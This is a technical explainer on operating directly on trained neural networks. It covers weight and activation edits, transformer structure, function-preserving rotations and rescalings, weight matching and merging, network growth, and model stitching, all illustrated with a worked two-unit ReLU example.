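# Operating directly on trained neural networks: model surgery, internal representations and the case for white-box thinking

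## What does it mean to operate on a trained network directly?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers in it. Training sets those numbers by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs and shifts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the error. When training stops, the numbers are fixed and stored in an ordinary file. Anyone who has the file can read and change any of them, though most people only give the network inputs and look at its outputs. One can also pause the calculation partway through, change an intermediate result and let the rest run. Model surgery is the usual name for changing the parts, wiring or weights of a trained network. People do it to shrink a network, fix a fault, avoid the expense of training again, or find out how the network works.

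### A network small enough to do by hand

The weights are the numbers that training sets. A network uses them in steps called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, which becomes the input to the next layer, so the whole network is a chain of functions. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, may add a constant (a bias, which also counts as a weight), and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number. The best-known such function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

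A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and the intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the input, and they are lost after the pass unless someone saves them.

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units (units that lie between input and output) and a single output:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
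output = 2·h1 + 1·h2
```

For the input (2, 1), the hidden values are ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(3) = 3, and the output is 2·1 + 1·3 = 5. Without the ReLU, the two layers would collapse into the single formula 3·x1 − x2, which also gives 5 for this input. For (1, 2), however, the formula gives 1 while the network gives 3, because ReLU changes h1 from −1 to 0.

An intervention can change such a network's weights, its activations, or its wiring, meaning which part feeds which. Changing the first output weight from 2 to 0 makes the output for (2, 1) equal 0·1 + 1·3 = 3, and the change lasts until someone reverses it. An activation edit leaves the weights alone. If the forward pass has produced the hidden values (1, 3) and the 3 is overwritten with a 0, the output is 2·1 + 1·0 = 2, and the next pass runs normally. Removing or zeroing a component to see what changes is called an ablation. A wiring edit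 could cross the original connections so that each hidden value goes where the other one used to go, which makes the output 2·3 + 1·1 = 7.

| Operation | Output for (2, 1) | Output for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 |
| First output weight set to 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Second hidden value set to 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden values exchanged | 7 | 6 |

The weight edit has no effect on the input (1, 2), because h1 is already zero there. Someone who tested only that input would conclude that the edit did nothing.

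These operations also overlap. Zeroing the second hidden value on every pass has the same effect as setting the second output weight to 0, and crossing the wires has the same effect as exchanging the two output weights. (Doing both exchanges at once makes the output 5 again; many changes to a network leave its function unchanged in this way.) In a network this small, where one makes a change mostly affects how long it lasts and how one carries it out. The location matters more in a language model, because the same weights are used for every word of a text, whereas one can change the activations at a single word and leave the others alone.

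### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks that people now operate on are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. This vector is the start of the residual stream. The layers that follow do not replace it. Each layer computes a correction and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and at any point it is simply the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. With h for the stream, and leaving out a rescaling step before each part, one layer does this:

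```
h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)
```

Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head uses weight matrices to compute three short vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The head scores the query at each position against the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. Another matrix turns the mixture into a vector of the right size to add to the stream. Because the heads' outputs are added together, researchers can study or delete each head separately.

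The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, processes each token separately. It has the same structure as the two-unit network above, a matrix followed by a nonlinear function and a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

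Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the model used in *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026), a study of editing and pruning, is small by current standards. It has 28 layers, a residual stream of 1,536 numbers per token, 8,960 hidden units (usually just called "neurons") in each MLP, and 1.54 billion weights, three quarters of them in the MLPs. Even at this size, a neuron's contribution is simply its activation times a fixed column of 1,536 weights. Editing that column changes what the neuron adds to the stream only on inputs where the neuron is active, just as the edit to the toy network's first output weight made a difference at (2, 1) and none at (1, 2).

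The running sum also makes the wiring easier to change than in a plain chain. Koltcov and colleagues remove a layer by passing the stream unchanged from the layer before it to the layer after it. The later layer still receives a vector of the right size, but the contents may no longer be useful to it.

Heads, neurons and layers are sub-modules, parts that can be located in the network's file. Researchers also talk about features and circuits, which are not parts in this sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes features as hypotheses about the variables a network uses, for instance that some direction in the residual stream tracks whether a text is in French. It defines a circuit as a small set of connected internal variables whose values suffice to reproduce a behaviour "under specified interventions". Whether something counts as a circuit therefore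 depends on the interventions specified, and a list of the network's parts is not enough to identify one.

### Low-rank updates

Any change to a weight matrix W amounts to adding another matrix Δ of the same shape. If Δ can be anything, then an editor of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has nearly 17 million numbers to choose. Many methods restrict Δ to something much simpler, and the simplest useful restriction is a rank-one update: one column multiplied by one row. In the two-unit network, the matrix of the first layer has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). Take the column (1, 1) and the row (0, 1), multiply them, and add the product:

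```
[1  −1]     [0  1]     [1  0]
[1   1]  +  [0  1]  =  [1  2]
```

For the input (2, 1) the hidden values are now 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 3, and the output rises from 5 to 8. For (2, 0) nothing changes, and the output stays at 6. Multiplying the row by the input gives the strength of the change, which is 1 for (2, 1) and 0 for (2, 0). The column gives what the change adds. A rank-one update therefore adds a fixed vector in proportion to how far the input points in a particular direction, which is why it appeals to people who want to alter one behaviour and leave the rest alone.

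A low-rank update is a sum of a few such products. Its best-known use is in fine-tuning, the further training of a trained network on new examples. *LoRA* (2021) starts from the hypothesis that the change a network needs for a new task has low rank even where its weight matrices do not. The method freezes W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update. For a matrix that takes n numbers in and puts m out, an update made of r products has r(n + m) values to train instead of n × m, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) notes. With r = 8 and 4,096 for both n and m, that is 65,536 values, one for every 256 in the full matrix. In the version that *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, B starts at zero, so the network's behavior is unchanged when fine-tuning begins. At the end one adds BA to W, and the network takes no more computation to run than it did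 before.

### Where the word "surgery" comes from

The surgery metaphor is older than transformers. In the early 1990s, Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* presented a method for deleting unneeded weights called Optimal Brain Surgeon. They explained that they called it a surgeon because it also calculates new values for the remaining weights, without further training. It uses the curvature of the error around the trained weights to find which weight can be deleted with the least increase in error, and how the others should change to compensate. They tested it on a nine-weight network that had learned XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), and it removed a weight while the error stayed at zero. An earlier method, Optimal Brain Damage, and the simpler rule of deleting the smallest weight each picked a different weight, and in those cases retraining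 could not repair the damage.

The phrase "net surgery" reached working programmers through a tutorial notebook that came with Caffe, a deep-learning library of the 2010s. The reader first changes a single number, setting the bias of one image filter to 1, and the filter's mean output moves from −0.02 to 0.98. The reader then replaces that filter's random weights with those of a Gaussian blur, and the weights of two other filters with those of a standard edge detector. The filters then blur images and find edges without any training.

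The last exercise moves weights between networks. CaffeNet, an image classifier, ends in layers that accept only an input of fixed size. The notebook's code copies their weights, number for number, into a second network with convolutional layers, which slide across an image of any size. On a larger picture the new network returns an 8-by-8 grid of classifications, 64 times the output, in three times the time. An earlier version of the Caffe notebook contained this exercise alone. The notebook existed by September 2014, when Sharir (2014), in *copying layer weights and biases between networks*, asked other users why the same approach had failed to carry one layer across. (The trouble was with computer memory: the new numbers have to overwrite the old ones in place.)

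OpenAI used surgery to save money when training OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (Raiman, Zhang and Dennison, 2019) describes how the team kept changing the network's inputs and structure during training. Each time, they worked out which weights they could keep and which they had to start afresh. In one test, which added 12 new inputs for each character in the game, they kept 98.68% of the weights. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison count 20 major operations in ten months, though their chart's caption gives 18, and estimate that retraining after each one would have taken 40 months. That estimate assumes a full two-month run every time, but a team short of money would surely have made fewer changes.

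Since then the word has come to cover most of what one can do to a network. In MosaicML's *composer.core.surgery*, it generally means replacing modules with faster ones. In Arrakis' *Model Surgery*, part of a toolkit for interpretability research, it means deleting, reordering or replacing layers for the length of an experiment. *BRAINSURGERY* (Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues, 2026) uses "tensor surgery" for operations on the stored file, from splitting a matrix into low-rank factors to renaming layers. Flax's *Model surgery*, a guide for users of Google's neural-network library, now defines it as "making modifications on an existing neural network's building blocks and parameters", which covers nearly all of these uses. Its examples include swapping two layers, making two layers share one set of weights, and replacing a layer with a function that returns its input. The guide for Flax's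 older interface defined surgery more narrowly, as adjusting the stored weights by hand, but neither definition requires knowing what the parts do.

### Outside and inside

Someone who can only send a network inputs and receive its outputs cannot perform any of these operations. Most people have only this black-box access to commercial models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with white-box access, which covers weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. It places degrees of grey-box access between the two, such as seeing a model's probabilities but not its weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines white-box access more strictly, including the training data and the whole training pipeline, which Casper and colleagues put under a separate heading. By that standard,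 someone who downloads a model's weights from the internet does not have white-box access, although the weights and a way to run them are enough for surgery.

A black-box user of the two-unit network can learn that (2, 1) gives 5 and (1, 2) gives 3, and with enough queries and some cleverness they might work out the formula. But they cannot set the second hidden value to zero to see what changes, or tell from the outputs that this value exists. Casper and colleagues likewise point out that black-box access prevents auditors of real systems from studying the parts separately. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes the advantages of querying, which works on any model regardless of its design and gives results that accurately reflect how the system behaves in use. Researchers still disagree about how much the deeper access is worth.

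White-box access clearly lets people do more with a network. Many researchers who work on the internals make the stronger claim that analysing a network teaches more about it than querying it does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a careful version of this claim in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. They argue that good behaviour on a finite set of tests cannot identify the mechanism that produced it, and that two networks with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways. They also warn that changing a behaviour by intervening on a network is much weaker evidence of understanding than identifying the mechanism behind it, and that the common assumption that such understanding makes AI systems safer is still largely untested.

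## Which changes to a network's weights leave its behaviour the same?

Two networks can have entirely different weights and still compute the same function. In the earlier two-unit network, for example, swapping the two hidden values and also the two output weights brought the output back to 5. A function-preserving change is any change to a network's weights or structure that leaves the output the same for every input. Engineers use such changes to compress and enlarge trained networks. They also limit what anyone can learn from a single weight, and help explain why weights copied from one network into another usually don't work there.

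### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

Suppose a layer computes the hidden values σ(Wx + b), where σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, and the next layer multiplies them by a matrix V. Let P be a matrix that reorders a list, and Pᵀ the matrix that puts the list back in order. Because σ treats every entry alike, it makes no difference whether one reorders before or after applying it: σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). If one reorders the hidden units and also reorders the columns of V to match, P therefore cancels:

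```
VPᵀ σ(PWx + Pb) = VPᵀP σ(Wx + b) = V σ(Wx + b)
```

For the two-unit network, the reordered version is:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
output = 1·h1 + 2·h2
```

For (2, 1) this gives 1·3 + 2·1 = 5, as before. Two units have only two possible orders, but the number grows very quickly with network size. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts it at 10^55,109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, compared with about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

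Rescaling depends on a property of ReLU. Multiplying a number by a positive constant c does not change its sign, so ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). One can multiply all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias by c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and get the same result. With c = 10 for the first unit:

```
h1 = ReLU(10·x1 − 10·x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
output = 0.2·h1 + 1·h2
```

For (2, 1) the hidden values are now 10 and 3, and the output is still 2 + 3 = 5. Any positive c works, so even this tiny network has infinitely many equivalent versions. A negative c does not work. With c = −1, the first unit gives ReLU(−1) = 0 and the output drops to 3.

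This exact rescaling fails for the smoother functions that many current language models use instead of ReLU, but other parts of a transformer allow something similar. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so one can double a head's queries and halve its keys without changing the score. In the original form of attention, one can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix, as long as the keys get a matching inverse. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that rotary position encoding, which most recent models use, removes much of this freedom. It marks a token's position by rotating its query and key, and this rotation sits between the two matrices that would otherwise cancel. One can still rotate and scale the coordinates in pairs. For a head with 64 numbers per query, that leaves 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096.

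### Rotating a transformer's internal coordinates

The residual stream allows a much larger change, because no part of a transformer applies a nonlinear function to the stream's numbers one at a time. Layers read from the stream through one matrix and write to it through another. The only other step is normalisation, a rescaling that the earlier description of a layer left out. In many recent models this is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length, up to a constant. Rotating a vector does not change its length, so rotating it before normalising gives the same result as rotating it afterwards.

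Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) use this in *SliceGPT* to prove that one can rotate the whole stream without affecting the output. Let Q be a rotation (or reflection) matrix, so that QQᵀ is the identity, and write the stream as a row vector x.

1. Multiply the embedding matrix by Q. The stream now starts as xQ.
2. Put Qᵀ in front of every matrix that reads from the stream. Since xQQᵀ = x, each attention or MLP block receives the same numbers as before and computes the same result z.
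3. Multiply every matrix and bias that writes to the stream by Q. The block now adds zQ to xQ, which makes (x + z)Q, so the stream is still the rotated version of the original.
4. Put Qᵀ in front of the last matrix, the one that produces the logits. The logits are then the same as before.

The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, and the result depends on the choice of coordinates. The vector (3, 4) has mean 3.5, and subtracting it leaves (−0.5, 0.5). A quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), where subtracting the mean leaves (−3.5, 3.5). Turning this back gives (3.5, 3.5), which points in a different direction from (−0.5, 0.5). Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, and LayerNorm's scales into the matrices that read from it. This leaves RMSNorm between the blocks.

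*SliceGPT* rotates the stream to compress the model. It runs sample text through the model, finds the directions in which the stream varies most, and rotates it so that these come first. It then cuts off the last coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The important directions differ from block to block, so each block gets its own rotation, and a small extra matrix converts between them. The rotation leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but the cut alters it. With a 25% cut and no further training, Llama-2 70B kept 96% of its average score on five question-answering and reasoning tasks, and a little fine-tuning raised that to 99%. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, still rose from 3.32 to 4.60. Without the rotation, deleting only a few of the smallest rows or columns raised perplexity into the thousands. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025)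 uses the same freedom to look for rotations that make the weights easier to compress, and treats SliceGPT as a special case.

### Why a single weight has no meaning of its own

The first output weight is 2, 1 or 0.2 in the three versions of the two-unit network above, and none of these values is more correct than the others. A rule like "delete the smallest output weight" removes the second unit from the original version but the first unit from the rescaled one. This lowers the output at (2, 1) by 3 in the first case and by 2 in the second.

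Gradients have the same problem. The gradient for a weight measures how fast the error changes as the weight changes, and people often treat a large gradient as a sign that a component is important. But at (2, 1), raising the first output weight by a small amount raises the output by the same amount in the original version and by 10 times that amount in the rescaled one. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested how this affects pruning in real models, including a version of the language model ELECTRA that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Kim rescaled the queries and keys of its attention heads, checked that the predictions were the same, and then pruned 22 heads from each version according to their gradients. The two choices differed in only four heads, but one pruned model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is about as good as guessing.

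That was the largest gap in 14 such tests. Still, Kim also proves that suitable rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads, and found that even the mildest rescalings tested changed the rankings. This can happen by accident, because compression software already rescales or rotates networks, for example to even out the weights before storing them with fewer bits. If a later step ranks components by gradient, the ranking depends partly on that rescaling or rotation. Two remedies are to balance the paired matrices first, or to remove each head and measure the effect.

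The same freedom makes it hard to combine separately trained networks. Suppose one training run happens to produce the original two-unit network and another produces the reordered version. Copying the second network's first output weight into the first network changes the output for (2, 1) from 5 to 4, although both networks compute the same function. Averaging all their weights is worse:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1)
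h2 = ReLU(x1)
output = 1.5·h1 + 1.5·h2
```

The second input now has no effect. When networks are trained separately from random starting weights, nothing makes corresponding units end up in the same position. The networks may not even have corresponding units, and reordering cannot solve that problem.

### Matching the units of two networks

If order is the main difference, one can try to undo it. Ainsworth and colleagues describe three ways to find an order for network B's units that fits network A:

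- Activation matching runs the same data through both networks and pairs units that respond alike.
- Weight matching pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights, and needs no data. The best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours, so finding the best overall match is computationally intractable in general. The method improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes.
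- The third method searches for the order that gives the lowest error when one averages the two networks. It works best and costs by far the most.

To test how well the networks have been matched, researchers mix their weights, A and B, as (1 − λ)A + λB, with λ going from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two ends. When the barrier is about zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, which means that every mixture along the line is a working network. In the two-unit example, matching makes the two sets of weights identical, so the barrier is exactly zero.

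Ainsworth and colleagues reduced the barrier to zero for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, but only with networks several times wider than normal. On ImageNet, which is much larger, matching cut the barrier by 67%. They also could not find linear connections early in training, and they constructed a set of weights that no reordering could connect. The effect therefore depends on how training works as well as on the network's design.

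Transformers need more than reordering. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, also rotated one network's residual stream to fit the other's, and used training data to refine the match. They tested small vision transformers and six-layer language models in the style of GPT-2:

| Loss barrier after | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
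|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The results are less clear at larger scales. Tran and colleagues found linear connections reliably when they reset and retrained only the first attention layer of a network. When they reset and retrained the full model, they found connections only on small datasets, and none on ImageNet or on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their method matches heads and MLP neurons but does not rotate the residual stream, so a better match may exist, and they point out that nobody has a way to prove that a given match is the best one. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports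 substantially lower barriers, including for language models in the Pythia family, using a method that transforms both networks instead of one. Since it reports lower barriers rather than none, I wouldn't read the two results as contradictory.

People mostly avoid having to match units between networks by starting from the same network. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when several models are fine-tuned from one pretrained model, each hidden unit tends to keep its role, so the units already match and averaging the weights can work. When the networks have different origins, another option is to train a stitching layer that converts one network's activations into a form the other can use.

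### Growing a network without losing what it has learned

Function-preserving changes can also make a network bigger. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens introduced two methods in *Net2Net* (2015). The first widens a layer by copying a unit and dividing its outgoing weights between the copies. If the second unit of the two-unit network becomes two units with output weights of 0.5 each, the output for (2, 1) is still 2·1 + 0.5·3 + 0.5·3 = 5. The second deepens the network by inserting a layer that returns its input. After a ReLU layer, this can be an identity matrix followed by another ReLU, because the values are already zero or positive. Training can then continue from the larger network. Adding a little random noise helps, because two copies with the same outgoing weights would otherwise receive the same gradients and stay identical.

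The OpenAI Five team had the same aim when they changed their Dota 2 system during training. Raiman and colleagues require that, for every state of the game, the new network with its new inputs give the same output as the old network with its old inputs. The simplest way to add an input is to start its weights at zero. In the two-unit network, the new input x3 has no effect on ReLU(x1 − x2 + 0·x3) until training changes its weight from zero.

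Keeping track of the weights was harder. New inputs could shift the old ones to different positions, so a weight left in place would multiply the wrong number. Raiman and colleagues named every input and wrote software to trace which weights each input was connected to before and after the change. Their faster version took 38 seconds, compared with about 15 minutes for one based on gradients, and both found the same connections. Inputs mix together after the first layer, so deeper in the network the software could follow only groups of inputs that the network processed separately. They also left unresolved how to continue training without the new weights disrupting the old ones.

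That work dates from 2019, and it is now routine to add components whose output starts at zero, as LoRA does by initialising its matrix B to zero. Theus and colleagues have also extended widening to the residual stream. They use a rectangular version of the rotation matrix to place a vision transformer's 256-number stream inside a 512-number one without changing the network's function, which lets them compare networks of different widths.

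### Where a network is exactly linear

Networks that compute the same function can have different gradients with respect to their weights, but their gradients with respect to the input are the same, as Kim notes, because these depend only on the function.

Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its value through, or off, giving zero. As long as a change to the input does not switch any unit, the network only multiplies and adds, so it is exactly linear (apart from a constant, if it has biases). Near (2, 1) both units of the example are on, so the network follows 3·x1 − x2, the formula it would have everywhere without the ReLU. The lines x1 = x2 and x1 = −x2 divide the possible inputs into four regions, each with its own formula:

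| Units that are on | Formula | Example input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3·x1 − x2 | (2, 1) | 5 |
| First only | 2·x1 − 2·x2 | (1, −2) | 6 |
| Second only | x1 + x2 | (1, 2) | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | (−2, 1) | 0 |

The input gradient at (2, 1) is (3, −1), and it describes exactly how the output changes with the input until the input crosses a line into another region. A large network has a vast number of regions, and a slight change to a picture can move it into a different one. This is one explanation for why input gradients of image classifiers tend to look like noise.

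Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping into the Black Box*, tries to remove the noise by replacing the on/off switch with a gradual one when computing gradients. The forward pass stays the same, but in the gradient a strongly active unit counts almost fully and one near the threshold counts about half. Satkiewicz used the modified gradients of three ImageNet classifiers to change pictures step by step towards a chosen class. Recognisable features of that class appeared, whereas ordinary gradients produced barely visible ones. Satkiewicz takes this as evidence that the on/off patterns encode a simpler linear model that the network has learned.

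That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, which consists of pictures and includes no numerical test of whether such a model exists. The gradual switch also brings back the problem of scale. At (1, 2) the first unit of the example is off, and with Satkiewicz's setting it counts for about 3%, but in the rescaled version, which computes the same function, it counts for practically nothing. Satkiewicz recognises that the setting should ideally vary from unit to unit, and adds that the method is hard to apply to networks with attention.

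The method in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) does handle attention, and works on models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. For a given text, Golden records the attention proportions, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each MLP, and treats them as constants. This leaves one matrix for each token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's final vector, with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic.

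The word "locally" is misleading here, because the matrices reproduce the output only for that exact text. For example, Swish, a common replacement for ReLU, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. At 1 the factor is 0.731. Freezing it gives the formula 0.731·x, which is exact at 1 but gives 0.804 at 1.1, where the true value is 0.825. Golden acknowledges that the matrices can be extremely different for nearby inputs.

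The tiny error is also less impressive than it sounds, since for any nonzero input and any output, some matrix turns one into the other. For the two-unit network at (2, 1), the formula 5·x2 gives exactly 5 but is wrong for almost every nearby input. Golden's matrices are more interesting because they come from the model's own calculation. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", their strongest directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "highway". Most of the analysis concerns this one text, so it is hard to know how often the matrices would be this easy to interpret.

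## Can parts of one network be replaced with parts of another?

The early layers of one network can often feed the late layers of another, as long as something in between translates the activations. To see why, take the original two-unit network as network A, and as network B a version that is both reordered and rescaled:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(10·x1 − 10·x2)
output = 1·h1 + 0.2·h2
```

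Both networks give 5 for the input (2, 1), but A's hidden values are (1, 3) and B's are (3, 10). If A's values go straight into B's output weights, the result is 1·1 + 0.2·3 = 1.6. A small map that swaps the two values and multiplies the one from A's first unit by 10 turns (1, 3) into (3, 10), so the output is 5 again.

Model stitching does the same with large networks. Write A≤i for the layers of A up to layer i, B>j for the layers of B after layer j, and T for the map between them:

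```
stitched(x) = B>j( T( A≤i(x) ) )
```

The weights of A and B stay fixed, and the only new part is T, the stitching layer, which is usually a matrix plus a constant. T applies the same matrix at every position of the picture in an image network, and to every token in a transformer. T has to be simple, because a powerful map could learn to do the work of the missing layers. To check for this, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, stitched an untrained network with random weights into a trained one. The stitched network performed poorly, especially when many random layers came before T, so T could not make up for useless input.

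### Two ways to fit the map

Direct matching ignores what the network is for and tries to reproduce B's activations. One runs the same inputs through both networks, stacks the activations into two matrices, HA and HB, with one row per input, and looks for the matrix M that makes HA·M as close as possible to HB. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, M = HA⁺·HB, where HA⁺ is the pseudoinverse of HA (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one). For the two small networks, the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) are enough to find the map:

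```
[1  3]   [0  10]     [3  10]
[0  3] · [1   0]  =  [3   0]
```

Task-loss matching trains T by gradient descent so that the final output matches either the correct labels or B's own predictions. It doesn't directly constrain the activations that B receives. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) got their most stable results by combining the two methods, starting the gradient descent from the least-squares solution.

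Bansal and colleagues score a stitch by its stitching penalty, which is the error of the best stitched network minus the error of B on its own. A penalty of zero means that A's early layers work as well in B as B's own did, and a negative penalty means that they work better. At a penalty of 3%, the stitched network gets three more pictures in a hundred wrong than B does.

### What the first experiments found

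Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They replaced the early layers of AlexNet, an influential image classifier, with layers from three other networks. One was trained on ImageNet, like AlexNet; one on Places, a collection of scene photographs; and one on a mixture of the two. They fitted each map on ImageNet pictures and measured how often the stitched network's first guess was wrong. The original AlexNet's first guess is wrong 43% of the time.

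| Joint at | Front from ImageNet network | Front from Places network | Front from mixed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Swapping layers directly, without a fitted map, gave an error of over 99%. With a fitted map, the first two layers were practically interchangeable, regardless of the dataset each network was trained on. The fifth layer from the Places network did much worse, which fits the common view that layers near the output are more specialised.

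Bansal and colleagues extended this to newer networks and drew a bolder conclusion. They took their results as evidence for an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations. They could join networks trained from different random starting weights at any layer, and error rose by at most 3%. When they joined a network trained with labels to one that had learned its features without labels, error rose by at most 5%. Better layers also improved weaker networks. Early layers trained on 25,000 pictures raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000, and layers from a wide network helped a narrow one, but not the other way round.

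Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two ways of fitting on three image networks. Task-loss matching was nearly perfect on ResNet-20, where even the worst joint kept 80% of B's accuracy. Least squares did clearly worse, and at several layers the stitched network collapsed. They also compared stitching with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular index of whether two networks arrange the same examples in a similar way. Stitches that worked well could have quite different CKA scores. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on a stitched network's error from kernel alignment. This need not conflict with the experiments, because such a bound implies that a stitch will be good when alignment is high, but a stitch can still be good when alignment is low.

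### Joining networks without fitting a map

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues proposed in 2022, remove the need to fit a map for each pair of networks. They replace a network's activations with a description that should come out the same in any similar network. One picks a set of example inputs, called anchors, and describes every other input by how similar its activations are to those of each anchor. With E for the early layers and a1 to ak for the anchors:

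```
r(x) = [ cos(E(x), E(a1)), …, cos(E(x), E(ak)) ]
```

The cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors. Suppose an input has the activations (4, 3) and two anchors have (3, 4) and (1, 0). The relative representation, which lists the input's cosine with each anchor, is (0.96, 0.8). If another network's activations are the same but rotated by a quarter turn and doubled in length, the input becomes (−6, 8), the anchors become (−8, 6) and (0, 2), and the relative representation is still (0.96, 0.8). Late layers trained on these similarities can therefore take them from either network.

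This is known as zero-shot stitching, because joining the networks takes no training. However, the late layers must already have learned to take similarities as their input, so the method does not work as is on an ordinary trained network. It also works only to the extent that the two networks differ by a rotation, a reflection or an overall change of scale. Rescaling a single ReLU unit breaks the method, even though it leaves the network's function unchanged. In the original two-unit network, the hidden values for (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.95. Multiplying the first unit's values by ten lowers it to 0.29.

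### Does a working stitch mean that the networks are alike?

Most of the early experiments joined corresponding layers. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of each one to every block of every other. They found that a layer could feed almost any layer at an earlier depth in the receiving network, however far apart the two were, although they had expected each layer to match one or two others at the same depth. Stitching still failed with random networks, so the connecting maps were not powerful enough to produce this result on their own.

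Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. A late layer may still contain everything that an early layer needs, or at least everything needed to identify the class. Alternatively, T may output activations that the receiving network would never produce itself but that happen to give the right answer, which they called hacking. To test this, they measured how far the stitched activations were from the expected ones. The distances were usually larger than with direct matching, but not by enough to settle the question.

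Even the two-unit networks allow hacking. This map from A to B is wrong as a translation:

```
B's first value  = 4·h1 + h2
B's second value = −10·h1
```

For (2, 1) it gives B the values (7, −10), and the output is 7 − 2 = 5. The output is right for every input, although B can never produce −10 itself, because its hidden values come out of a ReLU. Task-loss matching therefore does not favor the true translation over this one.

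In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found the same thing in real networks. They trained detectors to tell a layer's normal activations from abnormal ones, and in most cases the detectors could completely separate the activations produced by task-loss stitches from normal ones. They also tested whether each method could find the layer most similar to a given layer, which should be the layer itself within one network and the corresponding layer in another network of the same design. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer.

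| Method | Same ResNet-18 | Same vision transformer | Two ResNet-18s | Two vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

The transformers have 12 blocks, so random guessing would be right about 8% of the time. No method did well between two transformers. But task-loss matching often failed even within a single network, where the correct map changes nothing.

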